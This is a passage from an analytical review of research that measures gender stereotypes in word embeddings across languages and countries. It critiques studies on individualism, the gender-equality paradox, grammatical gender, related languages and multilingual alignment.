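Napp compared text scores with features of countries rather than with tests of people. Of the roughly 80 languages from each source, 63 had data on both national income and individualism. For individualism, Napp used the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's index, which rates how far a society emphasizes individuals over groups. The table gives the correlations.

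| Stereotype | Individualism, Wikipedia | Individualism, Common Crawl | Income, Wikipedia | Income, Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Science and arts | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

All these correlations are significant. The average stereotype was about twice as strong in the languages of OECD members, most of which are rich, as in those of other countries. When Napp put individualism and income in the same model, only individualism remained significant.

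Napp illustrates the pattern with Common Crawl text in English and Bengali, which stand for the United States and Bangladesh. The raw career gap is 0.042 in English and −0.003 in Bengali. But part of this difference probably comes from the word lists. Three of the eight male words are *he*, *him* and *his*, and three of the female words are *she*, *her* and *hers*. Bengali pronouns don't distinguish men from women, so the translations of these words largely cancel out. If the other five pairs showed the same association as in English, the Bengali gap would be about five eighths of 0.042, or 0.026. The pronouns could therefore account for about a third of the difference between the two languages.

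Napp's results hold after controlling for how gendered each language is, but this may not solve the pronoun problem. If the control puts English in the same category as genderless languages, as the 45-language comparison did, it misses the difference between English, which has gendered pronouns, and Bengali, which doesn't. Removing the pronouns from every word list would be a better check.

### The gender-equality paradox

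Napp's finding is surprising because rich, individualistic countries usually give women more equal access to education, work and politics. It resembles a disputed pattern called the gender-equality paradox, in which men and women differ more in countries where they are more equal. In the best-known example, women in Sweden are less likely to apply for engineering or mathematics programmes than women in less equal countries such as Algeria.

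The pattern doesn't apply to every difference between men and women. Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, reviewed 54 articles and reanalysed 27 large studies and meta-analyses. They found that in countries with better living conditions, differences in personality, verbal ability, memory for events and negative emotions were larger, while differences in sexual behaviour, partner preferences and mathematics were smaller.

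Some researchers attribute the paradox to innate preferences that people express more freely in rich and equal countries. Others think that stereotypes influence people's choices more when a society encourages everyone to express a "true self". Napp's finding supports the second explanation, since it suggests that the stereotypes themselves are stronger in those countries. It doesn't rule out the first, because text could also become more stereotyped by describing real differences in people's choices.

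The links between gender equality and larger gender differences may be weaker than they seem. Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025) describes a reanalysis of data on millions of people in more than 130 countries. The links disappeared once the researchers accounted for groups of culturally similar countries and for measurement quality. They argue that psychologists developed many of the tests in Western countries, where the tests work best. Elsewhere, an unreliable test makes men and women look more alike.

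This objection applies to word lists too. Napp's science and arts lists include *NASA*, *Einstein*, *Shakespeare* and *symphony*, which probably form clearer categories in English or German text than in Telugu. Noise in a list would make the stereotype look weaker in Telugu. Napp's results held after controlling for continent and language family, which addresses part of the objection but doesn't measure how well each list works.

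Another criticism is of the usual statistical method, which correlates a country's equality with the gap between its men and women. University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox* calls this method "highly misleading", and Asterisk's *The gender equality paradox that wasn't* reports that it overestimated the paradox by about 60 percent on average. Suppose that countries' average attitudes have a standard deviation of 10 points, but the gaps between men and women have a standard deviation of only 2. If the gap grows by 1 point for each standard deviation of equality, the correlation is 0.5, which looks substantial even though 1 point is only a tenth of the standard deviation of average attitudes.

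Napp's scores are also gaps, so a correlation of 0.56 does not mean that individualism has a large effect on the text. The average score doubles from non-OECD to OECD languages, which is better evidence that the difference is not trivial.

### Attitudes, jobs or better measurements

If stereotypes are stronger in the text of richer countries, one possible explanation is that societies attribute whatever they value most to men, so individualistic societies associate men with careers. *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?* (2024) offers some support from a survey in 62 nations, where people in more collectivistic nations expected relatively more communal traits, such as helpfulness, from men.

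But that explanation predicts that words for men should lie closer to career words in individualistic countries, and Napp found no significant change in those words. It was mainly the words for women that shifted, closer to family words and further from career words. On Wikipedia, an increase of one standard deviation in individualism went with a shift of 0.43 standard deviations in this direction.

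Napp considers a different explanation more plausible. In a society where women have equal rights, people may see a woman who spends more time with her children as following her own preferences, which makes it easier to conclude that women are naturally drawn to family life. In a more traditional society, people may see the same behaviour as obedience to a rule. This explanation fits the change in the female words, but a word embedding can't show why writers think women stay at home.

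A simpler possible explanation is that women and men in rich countries work in different jobs, and the text describes those jobs accurately. Napp found no consistent relationship with women's participation in the labour force, but participation doesn't measure which jobs women do. Women and men could participate equally in a country where most women work as nurses and most men as engineers.

The remaining possibility is that richer countries simply have better data. Their languages usually have more text online, so their embeddings contain less noise. Machine translation also tends to work better for them. Napp made several checks for such problems:

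- Replacing Google Translate with ChatGPT left the conclusions unchanged. Both programs probably work best in languages with a lot of online text, so they may share the same weakness.
- Using different English word lists gave a significant result again, but the correlation between individualism and the career score on Wikipedia fell from 0.56 to 0.35.
- Using effect sizes instead of raw gaps gave similar results. This rules out a simple difference in the scale of the embeddings, but noise also lowers effect sizes.
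- Limiting the sample to the largest contributors to Wikipedia, or to OECD countries, also preserved the pattern. These are the most useful checks on corpus size, because they leave out many of the languages with the least text.

None of these checks uses a test unrelated to gender. Researchers could run the flower and insect test in all the languages and correlate its scores with individualism. If the correlation were as strong as the one for careers, the quality of the data would be the likely explanation. Napp's conclusion would be much more convincing if the flower and insect scores were not correlated with individualism.

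The choice of stereotypes may also favour the result. Career, mathematics and science stereotypes are well documented in Western countries, and Napp notes that stereotypes about men's authority over women might be stronger elsewhere. *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics* (2024) trained BERT separately on text from different world regions and found that the words closest to *she* and *he* varied by region. A comparison based on Western stereotypes can therefore show only where those stereotypes are strongest, not which society stereotypes women most.

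### Evidence from polls and tests of people

Some studies that use no text also support Napp's finding. *Economic development strengthens gender stereotypes on career and family, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes Napp's later analysis of IAT results from 1.5 million people in 111 countries. Both male and female participants again associated men with careers and women with family more strongly in more developed countries. Because the analysis used no word embeddings, errors in translating word lists and differences in corpus size cannot explain this result. But the data come from Project Implicit, like those in the 25-language study, so the same doubts about who visits the website apply.

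A study of science stereotypes in 66 nations also used data from visitors to that website. According to PsyPost's *Gender science stereotypes persist across the world*, stereotypes were often strong in Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, despite their efforts towards gender equality. Scandinavian countries generally had stronger stereotypes than the United States.

Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. *Catching up with wonderful women* (2017), a reanalysis of data from 44 cultures, reports that earlier research found explicit gender stereotypes to be less common in more egalitarian societies. A recent study of 2,756 schoolchildren in five countries found that girls associated mathematics with boys and reading with girls more strongly where national gender inequalities were larger. Five countries are too few to establish a general pattern, but these findings show that the relationship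 between stereotypes and gender equality depends on the stereotype, the age group and the kind of test.

Christa Nater, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues conducted the largest recent comparison that uses opinion polls, testing whether stereotypes follow the roles that men and women occupy. According to the university's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, the data came from polls in 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents in total. The polls asked about traits of agency (such as ambition and courage), communion (such as affection and social skill), and competence (such as intelligence and creativity).

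In every nation, most respondents saw men as more agentic and women as more communal. The belief that women are more communal was stronger where more women worked in care and service jobs. In most nations, respondents saw men and women as equally competent, and this belief was more common where women earned more university degrees.

These results partly agree with Napp's, as both studies found that equality in one area can coexist with strong stereotypes in another. According to Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026), people in nations where women had more political power saw women as more communal, but not more agentic. The researchers suggest that women in government often lead departments for families and children, while men lead those for finance and defence.

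In the polls, more education for women was associated with more equal beliefs about competence, whereas Napp found stronger mathematics and science stereotypes in richer countries. Both findings can be true if people consider women as intelligent as men but still associate physics with men. A WEAT on science measures only that association, so a high score doesn't mean that writers think women are less able.

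The likely causes also differ. Napp's best predictor was individualism, while the poll results suggest that the cause is the jobs women and men actually do. Both findings could be consistent. *The gender gap in the care economy* (2025) describes the labour markets of economically developed countries as highly segregated by gender. If women in those countries are concentrated in teaching and nursing, text that accurately describes their jobs could produce much of the pattern Napp found. Adding a measure of job segregation to Napp's model would test this. If individualism then predicted little, the division of labour would be the better explanation.

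### English tweets from 99 countries

Comparing places that share a language avoids many of the problems with translated lists. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained a separate word2vec embedding on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries. For each country, they measured how far words on various themes leaned towards female or male words, and compared the results with World Economic Forum statistics on gender gaps.

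The table gives R², the share of the variation between countries that the two measures have in common. The researchers added a minus sign when the relationship was negative. A positive value means the words were more strongly associated with women in countries where women were closer to equality.

| Gender statistic | Government words | Workplace words | Intellect words | Childcare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
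| Overall equality | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Political power | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Professional and technical jobs | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| University enrolment | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.24 |

An R² of 0.28 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, similar to the match between text and the IAT across languages. The relationships were also fairly specific: government words were closely related to women's political power but hardly related to their university enrolment. Four lists of randomly chosen words never produced an R² above 0.09 for any of the 18 statistics. However, the researchers used a fifth of the countries to select the best words from each list, then included those countries in the final calculation, which inflates the results somewhat.

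These results are in the opposite direction to Napp's, although the two studies used similar measures of equality. In the tweets, workplace words leaned more female in countries with greater overall equality. In Napp's embeddings, career, mathematics and science words leaned more male in richer and more individualistic countries, and the combined stereotype score was higher in countries that scored as more equal on the World Economic Forum's overall index.

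Translation and grammar could explain the conflict, since they affected only Napp's comparison. Other possible explanations are that tweets differ from encyclopedias and web pages, and that different people write them. English tweets from Brazil or Japan come from tourists, foreign residents and people who have learned English, and these groups may not resemble the rest of the population. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could run Napp's exact English word lists on the English tweets, and translations of them on tweets in each country's main language.

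The amount of text also ranged from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to the maximum of 10 million for larger countries. The random lists are reassuring, because a general effect of corpus size should have affected them too. But size could still matter more for rare words than for common ones.

Even the strong result for government words could arise without a difference in attitudes. Britain had a female prime minister in 2018, so British tweets about the government would often have contained *she*, whatever their writers thought of women in politics. The measure may reflect who holds power more reliably than it reflects people's attitudes.

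Friedman and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 50 American states and Washington, D.C., where most writers are native speakers. Words for threats, such as *dangerous* and *toxic*, leaned more female where women earned less relative to men, with an R² of 0.51. The strength of this relationship depended on the algorithm. In a separate comparison, R² was 0.61 with their preferred version of word2vec and 0.30 with GloVe. Regional comparisons within a language can also produce false matches. Van Loon and colleagues found that the frequency of names explained most of the apparent link between tweets and racial bias.

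### Matching a language to a country

Income, job segregation and political power are measured by country, but most embeddings are built for a whole language, so the 25-language study gave each country the score of its most widely spoken language. India received the Hindi score, although hundreds of millions of Indians mainly speak other languages, and the researchers warn that the match may be poor. Some of their comparisons also counted countries with the same language as separate cases. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because countries such as Australia and Britain share a single English score.

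Napp worked in the opposite direction and gave each language the income and individualism of the country that contributed most to its Wikipedia. If 55 percent of contributions come from a country with an individualism score of 90 and 45 percent from one with a score of 30, this rule gives the language a score of 90, while an average weighted by contributions gives 63. Napp tried both methods, and also tested only the languages for which one country supplied more than half the contributions. The main findings held each time.

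Napp also used the Wikipedia contributions to match the Common Crawl corpora to countries, but these checks don't test whether a language's Wikipedia editors and web page writers live in the same places. A country's Wikipedia editors may also differ from its population. Napp points out that the corpora can't separate stereotypes held by men from those held by women, which matters if one group writes much more than the other.

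A better design would divide the text by country before training any embeddings. Researchers could score Spanish-language newspapers from Mexico, Argentina and Spain separately, then compare each score with polls from the same country. Using the same newspaper sections would keep the kind of text constant. If the three scores differed as much as those of different languages usually do, a single score for Spanish would be a poor description of its speakers.

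### Whether text shapes beliefs or records them

Even a perfect match between text and people's beliefs would not show whether either causes the other. People may write down what they already believe, they may learn beliefs from what they read and hear, or both the text and the beliefs may result from something else, such as the division of labour. These influences can also reinforce one another. An analysis of more than half a million science IATs from 34 countries found that stereotypes predicted sex differences in school achievement, and suggested that stereotypes and unequal participation in science strengthen each other.

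A link between bias in text and a social outcome doesn't show what causes the link. In *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction*, Napp (2026) used a survey of about 229,000 young people, mostly in Europe, and found that the gap between girls' and boys' dissatisfaction with their bodies was larger in more developed countries. Stereotypes that tie women to appearance rather than ability were also stronger there. Napp measured some of these stereotypes from Wikipedia embeddings, comparing *beauty* and *talent* with *woman* and *man*. The text may influence girls, but advertising or social pressure could affect both the girls and the writers.

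The 25-language study has a similar limitation. It calculates that text might influence how confident girls feel about science, which might influence how many women study it. The calculation assumes this order of events, but the result would also fit a society in which few women study science, girls lack confidence as a result, and writers describe what they see.

Experiments provide better evidence that language can shape beliefs. In one study, children were more likely to conclude that an unfamiliar skill belonged to one gender after hearing that "girls" are good at a game called gorp than after hearing that a particular girl was. However, that sentence stated a generalization directly, while an embedding mostly reflects patterns spread over millions of sentences. An experiment closer to the theory would give adults stories in which an invented group appears more often near some words than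 others, without stating a connection, and then test their associations.

American polls over time suggest that social change affects some beliefs. According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, most people polled now see men and women as equally competent, and in 2018, 86 percent considered them equally intelligent. Yet the belief that women are more communal has grown stronger since the 1940s, even though far more women now have jobs. This fits the idea that people respond to the kinds of jobs women do, but the polls didn't measure text, so they can't show whether writing changed before or after beliefs did.

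Friedman and colleagues note that researchers have also trained embeddings on English text from successive decades and compared them with statistics from the same periods. To study whether text influences belief or the reverse, researchers would need text and polls from many points in time. If changes in text regularly came before changes in belief, that would be evidence that text influences belief, although a third factor might affect both but reach writers first. A useful start would be to compare the polls from 1995 and 2023 with newspapers from the same nations and years.

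Another approach is to test bilingual people in both of their languages. If Turkish–German bilinguals showed a stronger career stereotype in German, differences between groups of people couldn't explain it. The languages might bring different associations to mind, but so might memories of the places where the person speaks them. Slower reading in a second language could also change the score. A master's thesis by Gallus tested English–Spanish bilinguals' attitudes towards social groups and reported a surprising preference for the group they did not belong to. It didn't test gender stereotypes, so it provides little evidence about the career scores. A more informative study would choose several pairs of languages with different text scores, test people who learned both languages in childhood, and include a flower and insect IAT to measure any general effect of reading speed.

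## Testing whether a language's grammar makes bias stronger

Some researchers think that grammatical gender makes people more biased. Speakers of Russian or Spanish use masculine and feminine forms in almost every sentence, which might strengthen their existing beliefs about men and women. This idea is a form of neo-Whorfianism, the view that the grammar of our native language subtly influences our thoughts (Kann, 2019). *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019) gives the example of the word for "key", which is masculine in German (*der Schlüssel*) and feminine in Spanish (*la llave*). If the view is right, German and Spanish speakers may think of keys slightly differently.

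*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* and work by Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan support a different claim, that grammar distorts the measurement by placing feminine nouns near words for women. Both claims predict higher bias scores in gendered languages, so a high score alone can't distinguish between them.

If grammar strengthens bias, speakers of gendered languages should also show more bias in tests that use no text, and bias scores from text should stay high when the word lists contain equal numbers of masculine and feminine words. If grammar only distorts the measurement, the scores should depend on the grammatical genders of the words on the lists.

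### Forty-five languages and two lists of words

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from the 45-language comparison mentioned in earlier sections, by DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra, in *How Language Shapes Prejudice Against Women* (2020). They measured how close 216 male and female words lay to 25 positive words, such as *love* and *lucky*, and 25 negative ones, such as *abuse* and *ugly*. The gap for each language is

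gap = (male–positive − male–negative) − (female–positive − female–negative)

where each term is an average cosine similarity. In French web pages from Common Crawl, for example, the gap is (0.2024 − 0.1570) − (0.1738 − 0.1676) = 0.039, so the male words have the more positive associations.

The average gap on Wikipedia was 0.0096 in gendered languages and 0.0022 in genderless ones. On Common Crawl it was 0.0158 and 0.0021. Whether a language was gendered explained 21 percent of the variance between languages on Wikipedia and 30 percent on Common Crawl. *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* (Young, 2020) reports that 19 of the 28 gendered languages had a significant gap on Common Crawl, compared with none of the 17 genderless ones. The contrast is less clear on Wikipedia, where 17 of 28 gendered languages and 4 of 16 genderless ones had a significant gap.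 One of those four is Korean, in which the female words had the more positive associations.

As Young explains, the researchers suggest that masculine nouns remind people of men. If a culture already sees men more positively, using these nouns regularly would reinforce that view.

DeFranza and colleagues also tested words for warmth, such as *sincere*, and competence, such as *capable*. The table shows how much more the scores leaned towards men in gendered languages than in genderless ones, and the share of variance explained.

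| Words tested | Wikipedia | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 0.0074 (21%) | 0.0137 (30%) |
| Warmth | 0.0071 (17%) | 0.0134 (34%) |
| Competence | 0.0079 (14%) | 0.0079 (14%), as printed |

The competence results for Common Crawl are probably a copying error. They repeat the Wikipedia results to the last digit, including the degrees of freedom, which fit the 44 languages in the Wikipedia data but not the 45 in Common Crawl. A separate analysis that accounted for language families gives a more plausible 0.0168 for competence on Common Crawl.

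DeFranza and colleagues' test for a three-way interaction is also misleading. Such an interaction would mean that the difference between male and female words in their positive and negative associations depends on the type of language. They reported none on Wikipedia (F = 1.237) and a strong one on Common Crawl (F = 6.086). But both tests have seven degrees of freedom, and an interaction of this kind has only one. A test of whether the eight group averages differ at all, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, gives the same two F values. The Wikipedia test was also bound to be weak, because the unusually high Chinese similarities add so much variation. The regression on the gap does test the interaction, which is significant on both corpora.

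The division of languages into two groups is also debatable. English and Esperanto count as genderless although both distinguish "he" from "she". Danish, Dutch and Swedish count as gendered although their standard forms have common and neuter nouns rather than masculine and feminine ones. On Common Crawl, these three have an average gap of 0.007, compared with 0.017 for the other 25 gendered languages. Both claims about grammar would predict this smaller gap, since both depend on masculine and feminine forms.

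### Checking the lists for grammatical gender

The Russian dictionary form of *honest* is *chestnyj*, which is masculine. Because Russian adjectives agree with nouns in gender, a translated list with many adjectives in this form may seem to favour men. The positive list contains five adjectives (*loyal*, *gentle*, *honest*, *lucky* and *happy*) and the negative list two (*ugly* and *rotten*). In the warmth list, 24 of the 25 words are adjectives, and in the competence list all of them are.

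In their supplement, DeFranza and colleagues describe translating the lists and removing duplicates, but give no rule for choosing between masculine and feminine forms. This omission makes the warmth result suspect. People usually consider women warmer than men, yet in gendered languages the warmth words leaned towards men. Using masculine dictionary forms would produce that result even if writers did not consider men warmer.

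But the extra adjectives can't explain much of the main result. If grammar caused the whole warmth difference on Common Crawl, each adjective would contribute about 0.014 on average. The positive list has three more adjectives than the negative list, which would add about 0.002 (3/25 × 0.014) to a difference of 0.0137. The average contribution is small partly because many adjectives, such as German *ehrlich* ("honest") and Spanish *leal* ("loyal"), have the same dictionary form for both sexes.

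Nouns may matter more, because translators can't choose their gender. The next table counts masculine and feminine words among the usual translations of the two lists in five languages. It leaves out verbs and the ambiguous word *cheer*, and counts a translation only once if it translates two English words. Neuter nouns and adjectives with a single form count as neither masculine nor feminine. "Lean" is the average similarity to male words minus the average similarity to female words on Common Crawl, so a positive number means closer to male words.

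| Language | Positive words (m / f) | Lean of positive words | Negative words (m / f) | Lean of negative words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 14 / 6 | 0.012 | 5 / 12 | −0.030 | 0.042 |
| French | 17 / 6 | 0.029 | 12 / 10 | −0.011 | 0.039 |
| German | 7 / 6 | 0.019 | 10 / 7 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Polish | 14 / 6 | 0.012 | 8 / 8 | −0.003 | 0.015 |
| Spanish | 14 / 7 | 0.012 | 15 / 8 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
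| Average of genderless languages | – | −0.004 | – | −0.006 | 0.002 |

Russian has the largest gap of all 45 languages on Common Crawl, and most of it comes from negative words that lie close to words for women. The Russian words for death, illness, hatred, poverty and prison are all feminine. French has the second largest gap, which comes mainly from its positive words, 17 of which are masculine. In Spanish both lists are mostly masculine, so the effects of grammar nearly cancel and the gap is small. On Wikipedia, Russian and French again have much larger gaps (0.021 and 0.023) than the other three languages (0.008 to 0.010).

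German fits less well, because the genders of its words would not predict a gap of 0.019. The translators may also have chosen different words, which could change some counts by one or two. Even so, the grammatical gender of the listed words could explain much of the gap in the two most "prejudiced" languages. It's hard to see why writers' attitudes to women would show up mainly in the negative words in Russian but mainly in the positive words in French.

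Researchers could settle this by counting the words of each gender on the actual lists for all 28 gendered languages and adding the imbalance to the regression. If gendered languages then scored no higher than genderless ones, the imbalance would explain the original result. They could also replace the positive and negative words with neutral nouns for objects, such as "spoon" and "table", keeping the same mix of genders. Any remaining gap would have to come from grammar, since people aren't expected to associate these objects with social groups out of prejudice.

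### Job titles and the Implicit Association Test

Tests of people avoid the problem of grammar in embeddings. In the second part of the 25-language study, the researchers compared IAT results on careers and family between 12 languages with grammatical gender and 13 without. The difference was 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03, so it could easily be zero. Participants' own ratings didn't differ reliably either.

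This result is evidence against a strong effect of grammar, but it does not rule out a moderate one, because the upper end of the interval is as large as the standard deviation between countries. The IAT was also in English, so it would not detect an effect that occurs only while people are using a gendered language.

The researchers did find a relationship with job titles. They translated 20 occupations and counted how many had different forms for men and women, like *waiter* and *waitress*. Languages with a larger share of such titles tended to have higher IAT scores (correlation 0.57, interval 0.22 to 0.79). Languages with grammatical gender usually have more of these titles, but not always. French uses the same noun for a male or female judge (*juge*) and athlete (*athlète*).

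They argue that this relationship is hard to explain if language only reflects culture, because the forms of job titles change slowly and don't depend on a text's message. Someone writing in Spanish to encourage men to become nurses still has to choose between *enfermero* and *enfermera*, while someone writing in Finnish that nursing is unsuitable for men would use a neutral word.

The argument would be stronger if languages with more gendered job titles also had stronger career stereotypes in their text. In the paper's table, the correlations between gendered titles and the association of men with careers and women with family are 0.28 for subtitles and 0.18 for Wikipedia, and neither is significant. The main text reports these correlations as 0.60 and 0.77, but the table gives those numbers for a different measure, the average distance of the job titles themselves from gender neutrality.

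The table's labels make the high correlations much less surprising. A word that refers only to women, such as *waitress*, will almost inevitably appear near other female words. A language with many such words will therefore have job titles that lie far from neutral, whatever its speakers' attitudes. The table doesn't support the idea that gendered titles strengthen career stereotypes in text, which then influence readers. Titles could still influence people directly. In the researchers' model, the share of gendered titles and the career score independently predicted IAT results, and together explained 41 percent of the variance with subtitles and 45 percent with Wikipedia.

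Other differences between countries could also contribute to the correlation with the IAT. Countries with older populations had higher IAT scores and tended to have languages with more gendered titles. Holding median age constant lowers the correlation from 0.57 to about 0.48. A better test would follow a language while its job titles change. If a country's newspapers switched from paired titles to neutral ones, researchers could compare the change in its IAT scores with the change in a neighbouring country that kept its titles.

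### Abstract words in nine languages

If grammatical gender strengthened associations with men and women in general, other stereotypes should also be stronger in gendered languages. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, studied whether abstract words, such as *justice*, are more strongly associated with men than concrete words, such as *rock*. They correlated native speakers' ratings of how concrete each word is with the word's position between female and male in an embedding of the same language. A negative correlation means that words closer to the male end tend to be more abstract. For single words in English, the correlation averaged −0.085 over 12 models.

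| Language | Grammatical gender | Words | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Common and neuter | 23,758 | −0.27 |
| Turkish | None | 568 | −0.24 |
| Persian | None | 2,924 | −0.19 |
| Italian | Masculine and feminine | 1,114 | −0.19 |
| Estonian | None | 33,031 | −0.12 |
| French | Masculine and feminine | 1,633 | −0.12 |
| Chinese | None | 23,961 | −0.11 |
| Portuguese | Masculine and feminine | 3,800 | −0.04 |
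| Indonesian | None | 1,428 | −0.03 (not significant) |

Ranking the languages by correlation doesn't group them by gender system. The three strongest correlations come from languages without masculine and feminine nouns, but Italian, French and Portuguese range from the middle of the table to near the bottom. Guilbeault and Desikan suggest that grammatical gender may add noise to the Romance scores and so weaken the correlations, but they can't separate this effect from differences between the sets of rated words.

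Grammar may skew the results as well as add noise. Many Romance endings that form abstract nouns are feminine, such as Italian *-tà* and *-zione*, French *-té* and *-tion*, and Portuguese *-dade* and *-ção*. Grammar would then make abstract words seem more associated with women and hide part of an association with men. The table therefore doesn't rule out a stronger stereotype in Romance languages, although it gives no evidence for one.

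The Dutch result also shows how much these correlations depend on the words that define male and female. The correlation was −0.27 with family words and other unambiguous pairs. It rose to +0.22 when Guilbeault and Desikan included the Dutch pronouns, because *zij* means both "she" and "they" and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". That change is twice the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

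### Why related languages are not independent evidence

Many of the forty-five languages inherited their grammar and vocabulary from a common ancestor, so they are not independent data points. Roberts and Winters (2013), in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out that cultures can be similar because of shared descent or borrowing. A statistical test that treats related cultures as independent overstates the evidence and can make traits with no causal connection appear linked.

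Roberts and Winters showed how easily this happens. They found a correlation between linguistic diversity and traffic accidents that remained after many controls. They also found that countries with higher chocolate consumption per person have more serial killers and rampage killers. Language Log's *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* lists other correlations from the same work, including one between acacia trees and tonal languages.

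Similarly, whether a language is one of the nine Slavic ones explains 39 percent of the variance in gender gaps on Common Crawl and 25 percent on Wikipedia, more than whether it has grammatical gender. This comparison favors the Slavic grouping, which was singled out only after looking at the results, but it shows that the apparent effect of grammar depends heavily on these languages. Without them, the difference between gendered and genderless languages falls from 0.0137 to 0.0090 on Common Crawl and from 0.0074 to 0.0050 on Wikipedia, though it remains significant on both.

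Shared ancestry also repeats any accident in the word lists. The word for "death" is feminine in all nine Slavic languages because they inherited it from the same source. If this noun makes negative words look female, it does so nine times. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n related ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between members of the group. If the Slavic gaps correlate at 0.5 because of shared ancestry, nine languages are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent ones.

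DeFranza and colleagues tried to control for ancestry with a model that gives each language family its own starting level. The control seems to have had no effect, since the estimated differences, 0.0074 and 0.0137, are exactly the same as in the regressions without families. The supplement reports 0.0096 and 0.0158 as the influence of language family, but these values equal the average gaps of the gendered languages, so they are probably the model's baseline.

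The language families they used are also too broad. Indo-European contains 29 of the 46 languages that appear in at least one corpus, from Hindi to Welsh, so the model treats Russian as equally related to Ukrainian and Persian. Indo-European is also the only family in the sample with both gendered and genderless languages, so a comparison within families depends on only three genderless languages (Armenian, English and Persian). Among Indo-European languages alone, the difference between gendered and genderless languages is significant on Common Crawl (p is about 0.04) but not on Wikipedia (p is about 0.2).

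Averaging the gaps within smaller branches, such as Slavic and Romance, reduces the effect of shared ancestry. With English kept separate from the gendered Germanic languages, this leaves 22 groups on Common Crawl and 20 on Wikipedia. The difference between gendered and genderless groups is 0.010 on Common Crawl (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.017) and 0.005 on Wikipedia (−0.0005 to 0.011). Shared ancestry probably doesn't explain the whole Common Crawl result, but the Wikipedia result is no longer significant.

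Controlling for language family doesn't account for borrowing between neighbouring languages, such as Romanian and the Slavic languages around it. It also can't show whether grammar affects people or only the embedding, because masculine and feminine nouns would distort the scores even in a sample of unrelated languages.

Controlling for national statistics helps only a little in isolating the effect of grammar. DeFranza and colleagues added measures of gender equality, corruption, religious diversity, climate and development, and the effect of grammar stayed almost the same. But they assigned these measures to languages based on Wikipedia usage, even for the Common Crawl data. On Common Crawl, the languages of more corrupt countries also had larger gaps. This could be another coincidence of ancestry and geography, since Scandinavian countries have little corruption and their languages lack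 the strong masculine and feminine agreement found in Slavic languages.

Even if every language were independent, the estimates would be imprecise. With 44 languages, the 21 percent of variance on Wikipedia has a rough 95 percent interval from 4 to 44 percent. With 45 languages, the interval for the 30 percent on Common Crawl is roughly 9 to 53 percent. The job-title comparison is even less precise because it has only 25 languages. Fifteen of them are Indo-European, so the 25 could realistically provide only as much information as 12 independent languages. The interval for the correlation of 0.57 would then widen to between about zero and 0.86.

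Adding more languages doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Gendered Language* (2020) recorded whether more than 4,000 languages have grammatical gender and found that women work less outside the home and have less education in countries where gender languages are more common. Word embeddings can't have distorted these outcomes. But the paper compares countries, of which there are only about 200, and neighbouring countries often share religions, laws and colonial histories as well as related languages.

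Roberts and Winters describe how researchers tested a proposed link between genes and tone languages. They compared its strength with that of thousands of other links between genetic and linguistic traits, to see how often equally strong ones arose. A similar test could be run on the 45 languages by replacing grammatical gender with other features, such as word order, tone or the presence of articles. If many of these also explained 20 to 30 percent of the variance in the gender gap, there would be no more reason to think grammatical gender causes the gap than to think those features do.

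## Measuring one multilingual model in several languages

Most of the embeddings in the previous sections came from a separate training run for each language. A chatbot that answers in both Korean and English uses one multilingual model, so a difference in algorithm can't explain a difference between its scores in the two languages. But the model has usually been trained on far more English than Korean, and it can apply an association learned from English sentences when it answers in Korean. Its Korean score may therefore reflect bias in English text as much as bias in Korean text.

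After pretraining, companies also train models to avoid biased answers, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If most of this training uses English, it may reduce bias less in other languages.

### Embeddings that share one space

Researchers first combined languages using word embeddings. They trained a separate embedding for each language, then aligned them by transforming one so that translations such as *dog* and *Hund* had similar numbers. Lauscher and Glavaš measured bias in such bilingual spaces and found that it mostly fell between the scores for the two languages measured separately.

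In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) tested whether measured bias depends on which language the embeddings are aligned to. They measured how far the masculine form of an occupation is from male words and the feminine form from female words. If Spanish *doctor* is 0.60 from male words and *doctora* is 0.70 from female words, the bias for that occupation is the difference, 0.10. The table gives the average over 257 occupations in fastText embeddings of Wikipedia.

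| Language | Before alignment | Aligned to English | Aligned to Spanish | Aligned to German | Aligned to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.083 | – | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.072 | – | 0.081 |
| French | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.078 | – |

Before alignment, English scored slightly higher than Spanish. Alignment to English, the usual choice, raised all three scores and put Spanish above English, though only the Spanish increase was significant. Alignment to a language with grammatical gender always lowered the scores.

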